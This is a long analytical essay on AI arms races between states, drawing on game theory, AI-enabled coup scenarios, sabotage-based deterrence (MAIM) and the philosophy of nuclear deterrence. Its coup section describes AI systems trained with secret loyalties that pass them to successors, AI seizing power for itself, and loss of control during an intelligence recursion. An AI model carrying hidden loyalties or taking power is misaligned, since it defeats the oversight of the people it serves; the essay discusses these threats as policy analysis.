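In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both countries would be better off if both paused, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for AI capabilities as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Root (2026) starts from the same game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. Katzke and Futerman instead see a trust dilemma, in which a country races only because it expects its rival to. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), call this game by its traditional name, the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone.

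Which game the countries are playing depends partly on how bad they think catastrophe is compared with defeat. In a simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, two equally capable countries value winning at 1 and losing at 0. If either races, there is a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe, which would be a loss of *C* for each.

- If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5.
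- If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. The other country gets −0.15*C*.
- If both race, each has an even chance of being the winner, which is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

Racing is always better if the rival races, because it adds a chance of winning and no further risk. If the rival pauses, racing is better only when *C* is less than about 2.3. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma below that value and a trust dilemma above it. A leader who agrees with McMahan that extinction is much worse than foreign rule should set *C* high and would prefer to pause if the rival did too, while one who thinks the two are about equally bad should set *C* near zero and will race whatever the rival does.

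A second racer may add risk. If the risk rises to 40 percent when both race, because neither dares to stop and test, the game becomes Chicken for values of *C* between 1.2 and 2.3. Above 2.3, each country does best to pause even if its rival races.

Roussel and colleagues also consider the case where one country is ahead. They find that the temptation to race is greatest when the two are almost level. A country with a long lead may prefer to pause, while the one behind races for a small chance to overtake. Pausing becomes easier for both if coming second is not so bad. These results depend on what leaders believe about the danger, which may be very different from the truth.

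For the companies, the situation in late 2026 looks most like a trust dilemma, since the heads of several leading ones have said they favour slowing down together. A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would also have reason to say this and then keep racing. Either way, a government can settle the matter among companies in its own country by passing a law that binds them all, but no authority above the United States and China can do the same for them.

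### Three routes to tyranny

A race could end in tyranny if a rival state wins it. Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination, and according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, the case for racing assumes that such a lead is possible. Katzke and Futerman think AI could provide one only if it improved very suddenly and could also stop other countries from retaliating with nuclear weapons, for example by locating every missile submarine. Otherwise, the winner would be rich and strong but could not safely give orders to a nuclear power.

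A country's own government could also win the race and then face no check at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI able to defeat foreign armies would give the people who controlled it enormous power over their fellow citizens. Racing makes this danger worse because a government in a hurry works in secret, so the public has little say in what it builds.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the US government brought all development of human-level AI into a single project. The government might be able to do this by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some control over the distribution of scarce materials, to deny everyone else enough computing power. She takes no position on whether this would be wise, but proposes ways to make it safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. Staff could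 raise safety concerns through a protected channel, and the project would have a plan in case someone inside it tried to seize power.

A single project would end the race between American companies, which could leave more time for testing. But it would also remove the competitors most able to notice and expose an abuse. The proposed board would restrain a president who obeyed the law, but it would be much less of an obstacle to one who was prepared to defy Congress and had the most powerful AI in the world.

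A government can also escape its checks gradually. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on the "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Free societies stay in the corridor as long as the state and the rest of society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AI could push a country out of it, either into a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone or into an "absent Leviathan", where private groups with powerful AI can ignore the state.

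Bullock and colleagues trace these changes through three parts of government. The first is the judgement of individual officials. A police officer can overlook a minor offence, refuse an illegal order or talk to a journalist, but an automated system may simply apply the rules its controllers give it. The second is the structure of agencies, which could change from offices full of people into systems that a few people design and run. The third is the channels through which citizens influence those in power, such as elections and public consultation. These changes can weaken the restraints on dictatorship even if no one plans one, since each might begin as an attempt to save money.

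The remaining route is a coup by a small group. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could make such people unnecessary by replacing soldiers and officials, and they identify three main dangers:

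- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally, and then order them to keep him in office.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone at an AI company could train a system to seem law-abiding while it secretly served that person. If the system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems or design weapons.

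Racing makes a coup more likely in three ways. A government that fears a rival's robot army has a reason to deploy its own before anyone has established whom it will obey. If tests are too rushed to detect an AI system's own harmful aims, they would probably also miss a loyalty that someone had secretly built into it. A project that races far ahead in secret gives its leaders the exclusive access to advanced AI that they would need for a coup.

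A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* commented that attempting such a coup would probably make it much easier for AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the takeover, and they could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. Better methods for making AI obedient would reduce the risk of AI seizing power, but they would also make the coup more likely to succeed.

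A coup in a country with a decisive lead over its foreign rivals could create a stable global tyranny, and advocates of racing want their own country to have such a lead.

### Whether a democracy must win

The best argument for racing is consistent with much of this. Its premises are that someone will build extremely powerful AI, that whoever does so first may gain a lasting advantage, and that a democracy is less likely than a dictatorship to use that advantage to rule the world. On this view, if a democracy slows down alone, its rival builds the same dangerous technology a little later and perhaps with less care. The democracy then accepts a larger risk of tyranny for only a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

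Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". They also quote an essay from the same year in which Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". A commission that advises Congress on China then recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first.

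People kept making the argument after later warnings about AI. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced plans for superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. Amodei was still using the same argument against a pause in November 2026.

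A democracy with a long lead could also use part of it to work on safety, which a country level with its rival could not do without falling behind. But this supports moving as fast as possible only if the leader actually slows down at the end. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to decide in advance what would make it stop, and to remain willing to abandon the race altogether.

The United States did not use its early monopoly on atomic bombs to conquer the world, but this is only weak evidence that a democracy could be trusted with the power to dominate everyone else. The country probably could not have conquered the world, because it had few bombs and could not reliably deliver them. Lackey reports that in exercises in 1947 nearly half of its strategic bombers failed to take off, and that in a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948 no bomber completed its mission as planned.

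Katzke and Futerman reply that the assumptions behind the race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, a rival has reason to attack before that country finishes building it. The country would have to avoid that war, keep control of the AI, and then preserve its own democracy. Even with an 80 percent chance of success at each stage, its chance of succeeding at all three would be only about 50 percent.

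This is a strong objection to racing as a first choice, but it doesn't show what a democracy should do if its rival is certain to race. The rival could still lose control of its AI or use it to dominate the democracy. Katzke and Futerman therefore rely on an agreement that each side can verify. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But if dsj is right that inspectors probably can't detect dangerous computing without invading everyone else's privacy, the countries may prefer a mutual pause but not trust each other enough to begin one.

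In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions the assumption that the race has a finish line and that whoever crosses it first gains a permanent advantage. Graylin thinks the competition with China is real, but that a strategy based on an incomplete picture of it could do more harm than the threat it is meant to counter. If AI spreads gradually through many countries' economies, coming second is unpleasant but survivable, and a democracy loses less by taking its time. Much of the fear that racing will produce a world tyrant rests on the same assumption, so anyone who rejects it should worry less about both a Chinese victory and an American one.

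People who share the worry in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* about restricting the strongest models would rather rely on wide access than on a democracy winning the race. If companies compete to release their models to everyone, then journalists, courts, opposition parties and smaller countries can use them to resist a would-be tyrant. This would reduce the exclusive access feared by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who also want several groups to share the most powerful capabilities.

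Wide access to models does not give everyone equal power, though. A newspaper that can run ten AI agents is still at a great disadvantage against a ministry that can run ten million. Wide access would also make the absent Leviathan more likely, by arming criminals and private armies along with honest citizens. OpenAI expects that openly available models will soon be about as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could shut its agents down because they were running on its own computers, but nobody can shut down every copy of a model that is free to download.

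## Threatening harm to prevent a disaster

A government that deters a nuclear attack by threatening the attacker's cities is threatening to kill millions of innocent people. Nobody dies if the threat works, but if it fails, the government must either break its word or commit a massacre that may no longer protect anyone. In the 1980s philosophers argued about whether making such a threat is ever permissible. Some plans for preventing an AI catastrophe also depend on threats to sabotage a rival's AI project or bomb its data centres.

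### Kavka's special deterrent situation

Gregory Kavka favoured deterrence over disarmament but thought it raised a moral puzzle. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff, so the country must actually intend to retaliate. But if a surprise attack destroyed the country, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and set back the world's recovery. It might add enough fallout and dust to the atmosphere to end the human race.

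Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. A person or government is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the act occurs.
2. This intention would very likely prevent the act.
3. The possible harms on both sides are very large, and weighing them by their probabilities strongly favours having the intention.
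4. If the act occurred anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Bluffing is usually a promising alternative to a sincere threat, so Kavka expected few real cases. He thought nuclear deterrence might be one, because strategists often claimed that a nuclear threat works only if the government intends to carry it out.

Kavka's first paradox is that in such a situation it is right to form an intention that would be wrong to act on. Acting on it is wrong by definition. To show that forming it is right, he relies on the principle that when a disaster would also be a grave injustice, people should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as this carries at most a small risk of their doing something evil. The intention to retaliate meets that test because it will very likely prevent the attack and so never lead to retaliation.

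This conflicts with the wrongful intentions principle, on which it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious. A man who plans a murder, and fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first, seems as bad as a murderer. Making the intention conditional changes little. A woman who intends to kill her neighbour if he insults her again is nearly as bad even if he stays polite.

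Kavka replies that intentions like these matter mainly because they lead to acts. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and its whole purpose is to make sure nobody has to act on it. The person who forms it may have no desire to retaliate.

He drew two further paradoxes from the same case. A fully rational and good person could not form the intention to retaliate, because she would know she had conclusive reasons not to act on it. She could only try to become a worse person, perhaps through re-education that taught her to value revenge above innocent lives, and it might be right for her to try. Similarly, a government already vengeful enough to retaliate might do wrong by reforming itself. Strategists had suggested getting round the problem by giving control of the weapons to people eager to punish, or to a machine that would retaliate automatically.

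### Whether intending a wrong is itself wrong

The philosopher Anthony Kenny defends the wrongful intentions principle in *The Logic of Deterrence*. He accepts that a condition can sometimes make an intention innocent. For example, an official may intend to imprison a defendant if a court convicts him, but only because imprisoning convicted people is permissible. Kenny thinks massacring civilians is never permissible, so a government may not intend to do it even on the condition that someone attacks first.

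Kenny concedes that leaders can deter an attack without deciding in advance to retaliate, since the enemy only has to fear that they might. But he thinks it is just as wrong to be willing to commit murder as to intend it. Everyone in the chain of command also has to be ready to kill millions if ordered to, and Kenny, who admired the military profession, found it horrible that this had become the mark of a good serviceman. He suggests asking defenders of deterrence what they would do if it failed, and says that someone who would retaliate has "murder in his heart".

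Kenny supports his view with Bishop B.C. Butler's argument that nobody can intend to respond to an event they are certain will never happen, so anyone with a real deterrent intention accepts some chance of acting on it. Kavka agrees that some chance remains, but says it only has to be small enough, given how bad the attack and the retaliation would be. He thinks Kenny's only reason for demanding certainty is the principle itself.

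Another critic, James Sterba, gives the example of a robber who sincerely threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his money. The threat will probably work, but making it is plainly wrong. Kavka answers that the robber isn't preventing a serious injustice. If the man had stolen the money from the robber, and the robber needed it back at once to pay for an operation to save his child's life, the threat would no longer be clearly wrong.

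Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, raises an objection that is harder to answer because it starts from the people under threat. He compares two imaginary machines that can deflect half of an enemy's missiles in flight. The first sends them to targets chosen in advance, and its owners have chosen the enemy's cities. The second returns them to their launch sites, many of which happen to be near cities. Both machines might kill the same number of civilians, but Dworkin would permit only the second. If the enemy moved its launch sites into a desert, the second machine would protect its owners as well as before. The first machine's owners need civilians to be in danger, so if the enemy dispersed its population, those owners would have to work out where people had gone and aim there.

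Kavka thinks this shows that the owners have different values but does not make either machine impermissible. He compares deterrence to throwing dynamite out of a window just before it explodes, which he considers permissible even if it might injure people outside. The comparison misses Dworkin's point, because the person throwing the dynamite would be just as safe if nobody were outside, whereas the threat to destroy a city would deter much less if the city were empty.

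Kavka has a stronger reply to Dworkin's other demand, that governments must be able to justify a threat to the people it endangers. A child in Moscow might gain nothing from American deterrence, but people who never drive also bear some of the risk from cars, and few would say that cars are permissible only if non-drivers benefit overall.

### Gauthier's retaliators and Lewis's bargain

David Gauthier agreed with Kenny that people should judge an intention and the resulting act together, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Writing about rationality, he thought that if intending to retaliate is rational because it offers the best chance of preventing an attack, then retaliating must also be rational when the threat fails, even though it would then do more harm than good by the retaliator's own standards. One of his arguments was that people who could carry out such threats would do better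 on average than people who could not.

Kavka replies that a trait can benefit someone without being rational. An eccentric billionaire might give fortunes to everyone with some irrational habit, which would be a good reason to acquire the habit but would not make it rational. He also warns against treating special deterrent situations like ordinary punishment. A court that punishes one burglar may deter others, but in these situations any such benefit is absent or too small to matter.

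His main reply is a story about a woman who will receive a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make her very sick for a day. The payment depends only on her intention. By the afternoon the money is already in the bank, so drinking the toxin would gain her nothing. Forming the intention was rational, if she could manage it, but acting on it is not. Retaliating is like drinking the toxin, because the attack it was supposed to prevent has already happened.

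David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), sides with Kavka. Forming an intention and acting on it are separate acts, so Lewis sees no contradiction in approving of one and condemning the other. An officer who was ready to retaliate even when it would do no good would be both a benefactor of his country and a man prepared to commit a massacre. Lewis doesn't think anyone needs an overall verdict on him.

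But Lewis denied that real nuclear deterrence was like this. He compared the paradox to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven other people's souls in exchange for one's own. Whoever accepted would seem to be both heroic and damned. Lewis thought a Christian should answer that the Devil has no power to save anyone, so the case cannot arise.

Paradoxical nuclear deterrence could not arise either, in his view, because no president could know that retaliation would be useless. After a large attack, the president would know that many bombs had exploded, but not how much of the country was left. A strike on the enemy's unfired missiles might save the survivors, provoke another attack, or achieve nothing. It would be a terrible gamble, but might be the right one. Lewis therefore thought a government should intend to strike back only if, and only as far as, it would be right. He was confident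 that this would deter any enemy, since even a strike aimed only at missiles would destroy much else, and the small American arsenal of the late 1940s had deterred Stalin.

Kavka was less confident about a similar policy, which he called Scrupulous Retaliation, of striking only military and economic targets far from cities. It would probably deter cautious leaders, but a government also has to deter reckless ones, and it may be as slow to recognise them as the democracies were with Hitler. The enemy could also move its most valuable assets into cities. If the milder threat made war more likely, it might put more civilians in danger than the harsher one.

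He concluded that nobody knows whether nuclear deterrence involves the paradox. If it does, he would keep the wrongful intentions principle for ordinary cases and make an exception for special deterrent situations. But the exception covers only people who are right about the facts, and would not have covered Bertrand Russell.

### Russell's ultimatum

In 1945, Russell proposed forcing the Soviet Union to join a confederation of nations. The other nations would give it time for "mature consideration" before going to war. Russell added that a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find". Lackey sees little difference between this plan and an outright call for war, since the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty.

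Russell was still arguing for an ultimatum in January 1948. He wrote that the Soviet government would very probably give way if the rest of the world insisted on international control of atomic energy, to the point of going to war. If it refused, he argued, a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin", because only one side would have atomic bombs. That November, at a London conference for school leaders and students, an audience member asked how he knew the war would be short. He replied that "some people who knew" had told him.

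In 1959 an interviewer asked Russell whether he would have been prepared to use the bombs if the Soviet Union had not given way. He said yes, because nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called.

Russell's policy of threatening the Soviet Union with atomic war could have brought about the Soviet domination he wanted to prevent. According to Lackey, the United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948, and its bombers could not reliably deliver them. The Harmon report of 1949 argued that even a hundred accurately placed bombs would not cripple the Red Army's ability to move west. Lackey thinks an atomic war in 1948 would have massacred innocent Russians, after which the Red Army would have occupied all of continental Western Europe. The ultimatum alone might have provoked that occupation.

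The case for the ultimatum depended heavily on the belief that a war would be short, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the Soviet Union had a 20 percent chance of refusing, and a short war would cause 10 units of harm. The expected harm from the ultimatum was then 2 units. If doing nothing carried a 10 percent chance of a much larger war later, causing 50 units of harm, its expected harm was 5 units, so the ultimatum was better. But if refusal would really have led to a long war and the occupation of Western Europe, causing 40 units of harm, the expected harm from the ultimatum was 8 units, and doing nothing was better. Russell could have wrongly expected a short war even if his values and arithmetic were sound.

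The size of the American arsenal was one of the best-kept secrets of the period, so Lackey blames Russell for failing to consider that he might not know it, rather than for not knowing. Someone who waits because of a false estimate can often act later when better information arrives, but a government that has started an atomic war cannot undo it. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for drastic action than for waiting, unless waiting is just as irreversible. Russell believed it was, since the American monopoly would soon end. People who expect a rival to build superintelligence within a year or two face the same pressure to act before it is too late.

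### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival use AI to dominate the world. They expected governments to threaten sabotage, and proposed turning those threats into a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that saw a rival's project becoming dangerous might first secretly degrade the project's training runs. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres.

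The suggested trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this could let one country leap so far ahead of its rivals that it might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence. The recursion could also lead to a loss of control over the AI systems, which would threaten the country's allies as well as its enemies.

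The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation comes after the disaster, when it may be useless, while sabotage comes before and might prevent it. Kavka's requirement that carrying out the threat would be wrong therefore often won't be met. A government that could stop a reckless superintelligence project by corrupting some files would probably be right to do so, and intending to do it would raise no paradox. But for the same reason, governments are more likely to carry out threats of sabotage than nuclear threats.

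The harm to innocent people depends on how far a government goes. Corrupting a training run hurts hardly anyone, while a missile could kill the technicians in the building. A threat against the machines would pass Dworkin's test, because it would work just as well if the building were empty, but a threat to punish the population by cutting off its electricity would fail.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether the threat is necessary. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for domination is the coercive act and that threatening sabotage is self-defence. They also think governments would spy on and sabotage one another's projects whether or not anyone proposed it, so the choice is between organised and disorganised sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt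 that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI recursively improving AI could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one.

The threat also might not deter anyone. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. Even the successful Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises simulating a race between the United States and China, players often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects and did not stop them.

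Rehman and colleagues add that a country loses its project whether it obeys the threat or suffers the sabotage. If sabotage is the only penalty, a government that expects a 90 percent chance of losing its project may as well continue, because stopping makes the loss certain. To deter that government, a rival would have to threaten something worse than losing the project. MIRI thinks this could push governments into threatening targets unrelated to AI, or even general hostilities.

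Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the system can be useful without stopping every project. A determined government would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable argument that the system could slow a rival down, but it is far from showing that success is very likely, as Kavka required.

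### Seeing the trigger

Kavka did not list an observable trigger among his conditions, and he had little need to for nuclear weapons, because a government can usually tell that someone has destroyed one of its cities. It may find it much harder to tell that AI systems in a foreign data centre have taken over research from humans. If it cannot tell, the threat is less likely to deter and more likely to lead to a mistaken attack.

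Jason Ross Arnold argues this point in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. MIRI adds that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that a country could approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a foreign spy would have to judge when it had begun doing all of it. MIRI considers it circular for a government to demand inspections by threatening sabotage, because the threat is credible only if the government can already see what its rival is doing.

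Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be time to act, since most projections have a recursion taking months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require an exact line. American generals have said they might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons if it were destructive enough, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout on that scale, and a rival may be careful because it doesn't know how the country would respond. If a country is instead unsure whether its rival has crossed the line at all, it may strike too early.

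Rehman and colleagues warn of such premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race itself, and argue that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. That is plausible while governments share information. Without shared information, officials would rely on secret estimates of how close a rival was and how well sabotage would work. They could be wrong about both, as Russell was about the American arsenal.

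Barnett and Scher describe narrow conditions for stability. Each project's security must be strong enough to keep its technology from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments observe and sabotage it. They rate the risk of war under such a system as high, and the risks of losing control and of bad lock-in as moderate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, including cyberattacks, only the threat of ballistic strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A government that feared theft by criminals might find this agreement hard to keep.

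### Bombing data centres to enforce a treaty

Supporters of a halt have proposed using force under a treaty instead. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *TIME* that countries in an international moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not joined. MIRI's later draft treaty also allows attacks as a last resort.

Russell's ultimatum is a close precedent, because by 1948 he too wanted to impose international control of a dangerous technology on a country that had refused it. An air strike on one building is far more limited than an atomic war against the Soviet Union. But the attackers cannot be sure that the country that owns the building will treat the strike as limited when it responds.

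A treaty makes the violation that would trigger an attack easier to detect. MIRI recommends drawing the line at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, long before AI systems can do AI research on their own. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how independently an AI system is doing research. However, an early line also means attacking a project before anyone knows how dangerous it would have become, so there is weaker evidence that the attack would prevent a disaster.

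The threat may also be necessary. A country that cheated on a voluntary halt could gain an enormous advantage, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept one without some way to detect and stop violations. Whether the threat would work depends on the target. A small country with one large data centre and no nuclear weapons would probably back down, and if it didn't, a strike might stop its project for years. A nuclear power could hide or rebuild its chips and threaten to retaliate.

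Whether it would be wrong to carry out the threat against a nuclear power depends on how dangerous the AI project is. Suppose a strike would certainly stop the project but had a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, an expected toll of 200 million deaths. If the project had a 50 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, the strike would prevent four billion expected deaths and might well be justified. If the chance were 1 percent, the strike would prevent 80 million expected deaths and would be wrong. If the treaty's members still needed a sincere threat to keep the country from cheating in the 1 percent case, they might be in a real special deterrent situation.

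Lewis's argument about the president after a nuclear attack also applies to them. They could not know which of these estimates was right, and a leader who sincerely promised to strike only when it was justified might still bomb a harmless project. A strike might also only delay a project, as MIRI says of sabotage. It could then prevent fewer deaths, but the risk of war would be no lower.

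## Rules for choosing without reliable probabilities

In 1980 Gregory Kavka considered the choice between nuclear deterrence and unilateral disarmament. Deterrence, as he described it, carried a smaller risk of a worse disaster, nuclear war, while disarmament carried a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival superpower. He thought people could be confident of those rankings although they had no reliable numbers for how likely or how bad the outcomes were. Kavka called this kind of deep uncertainty "two-dimensional uncertainty", a term McMahan quotes.

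Philosophers proposed several rules for such choices, and the rules often conflict. Some invented numbers make the conflicts easier to follow. Suppose the two policies carry these risks over thirty years:

| | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Disarmament | 1% | 30% | 31% |

We assume that war and domination never happen together, so we can add their probabilities, and that if neither happens, the world is equally good under both policies.

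### Maximin

A government that follows maximin chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule requires no probabilities, which is its main attraction here. If disarmament made nuclear war impossible, the worst outcome of disarming would be domination, and a government that followed maximin and thought war was worse would have to disarm.

In the table, though, disarmament still carries a 1 percent risk of war. Both policies therefore have the same worst outcome, and maximin favours neither. Describing the outcomes in more detail can break the tie. A disarmed country could suffer a nuclear attack but could not fire back, so fewer people would probably die than in a war between two nuclear powers, and maximin would favour disarmament again. The recommendation then depends, awkwardly, on how much detail we use to describe a war.

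Ignoring probabilities is also a serious fault when people know something about them. If deterrence had a one in a million chance of ending in war, and disarmament was certain to end in Soviet rule, maximin would still require disarmament. For someone who agreed with Hook that Soviet rule was worse, maximin would require keeping the weapons even if war was nearly certain.

### Expected utility and Lackey's factor of fifteen

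Expected utility accounts for both probability and badness. If domination counts as 1 unit of harm and nuclear war as *w* units, then with the table's numbers, the expected harm is 0.10*w* + 0.02 under deterrence and 0.01*w* + 0.30 under disarmament. Disarmament is better if 0.09*w* is greater than 0.28, meaning war is more than about 3.1 times as bad as domination.

A person can use this result without knowing exactly how bad war is. It is enough to be sure that war is either at least five times as bad or at most twice as bad. But the method still relies on the four probabilities in the table, and changing them changes the threshold.

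The philosopher Douglas Lackey tried to compare nuclear policies without estimating the exact probability of war under each. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) summarises his 1982 calculation, which compared the most likely kind of nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fire, with the most likely kind after American disarmament, in which only the Soviet Union fires. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If saving lives is the main test of a policy, deterrence is then better only if a one-sided attack after disarmament would be more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence.

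Suppose a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people and a two-sided war 150 million. If disarmament carried a 15 percent risk of attack, expected deaths would be 1.5 million, and deterrence could match that only by keeping the risk of two-sided war at 1 percent. Lackey did not believe that deterrence reduced the danger by a factor of fifteen, so he condemned deterrence on utilitarian grounds.

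His argument requires only a ratio of two probabilities, but that ratio is also hard to know. Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, which is some evidence that being unable to retaliate is dangerous. But Japan was already fighting the United States in 1945, so its fate is a poor guide to whether Soviet leaders would have attacked a disarmed America in peacetime.

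A count of deaths also leaves out domination that kills nobody, such as a surrender under nuclear blackmail. Lackey acknowledged that many people worried about blackmail, and he addressed it in his longer works on the subject. One way to include domination is to treat it as equivalent to some number of deaths. With Lackey's ratio, the death tolls above and the probabilities in the table, disarmament remains better unless Soviet domination is worse than about 53 million deaths. Someone who thinks losing political freedom for generations is worse than that will reject his conclusion even if they accept his casualty estimate.

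Lackey used a story about a dictator with a hundred prisoners to defend counting expected deaths. The dictator offers the prisoners a choice of two lotteries. In one, he draws one name and executes that prisoner. In the other, he draws one of a hundred numbers and executes everybody if it is 54. Each prisoner has a 1 percent chance of dying either way, and Lackey thought a prudent prisoner would have little reason to prefer either lottery.

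The two lotteries differ for the group because the lottery with names is certain to leave ninety-nine survivors, while the lottery with numbers might leave none. Anyone who agrees with McMahan that it is extremely important that future generations exist has a reason to prefer the lottery with names, and to consider a war that might end humanity worse than its death toll alone implies.

Some people go further and treat extinction as infinitely bad. This view has the same main fault as maximin, because it would justify any amount of tyranny, even if the tyranny was certain, for the tiniest reduction in the chance of extinction.

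### Kavka's principle and McMahan's objection

Kavka held that when disasters of this size are possible, policies should be chosen for their good consequences even if nobody can reliably calculate expected utilities, as long as some possible outcomes are vastly worse than others. This leaves open how to judge which policy has the better consequences without such calculations.

His answer was the disaster avoidance principle. As McMahan quotes it, a chooser who can only rank the outcomes and their probabilities should select the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". In the table, that option is deterrence, which has a total risk of 12 percent against 31 percent for disarmament, although it carries ten times the risk of war. The principle appeals to people who would be content to escape both disasters and want the best chance of doing so.

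Kavka limited the principle to cases where the chance of avoiding disaster is good. He conceded that if nuclear war were very likely under deterrence, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope", and keeping the disaster as small as possible would matter more. He thought the probability of war was low.

Even within those limits, the principle treats all disasters as equally bad. If one policy carried a 30 percent risk of human extinction and another a 31 percent risk of Soviet domination, the principle would favour the first. The result also depends on which outcomes people count as disasters. Disarmament might have made the Soviet Union more willing to invade Western Europe with conventional forces. McMahan considered this possibility the strongest challenge to his claim that disarmament had no other serious drawbacks. If a large conventional war counts as a disaster, disarmament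 carries a higher total risk of disaster.

McMahan replied that NATO's European members had a much larger combined economy than the Warsaw Pact and, with American help, could afford a defence strong enough to defeat an invasion. He added that many defenders of nuclear deterrence called modern conventional war only slightly less terrible than nuclear war. If they were right, the prospect of a conventional war should deter an attacker nearly as well as nuclear weapons did.

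He also found a gap in the principle itself. Kavka had assumed that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament. That does not establish which policy has the lower total risk, as another set of invented numbers shows:

| | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Disarmament | 2% | 21% | 23% |

War under deterrence (20 percent) is still less likely than domination after disarmament (21 percent), but disarmament now has the lower total. From most to least likely, the four outcomes are still domination after disarmament, war under deterrence, domination under deterrence, and war after disarmament. A government that knew only this order could not tell which of the two tables described its situation, yet under the principle it should choose deterrence in one case and disarmament in the other.

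To close the gap, Kavka also had to assume that nuclear war after disarmament was at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan doubted this because he thought a full-scale nuclear war was very unlikely once one side had no nuclear weapons. And supporters of deterrence had themselves warned that small weaknesses in the American arsenal might let the Soviet Union coerce the United States into surrender.

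A defender of Kavka could answer that people can sometimes rank the two totals directly. A climber may be confident that one route is safer than another without knowing the separate odds of rockfall and avalanche. This reply is reasonable if the confidence comes from experience with both routes. The United States had experience with deterrence, but it had never been without nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union had them.

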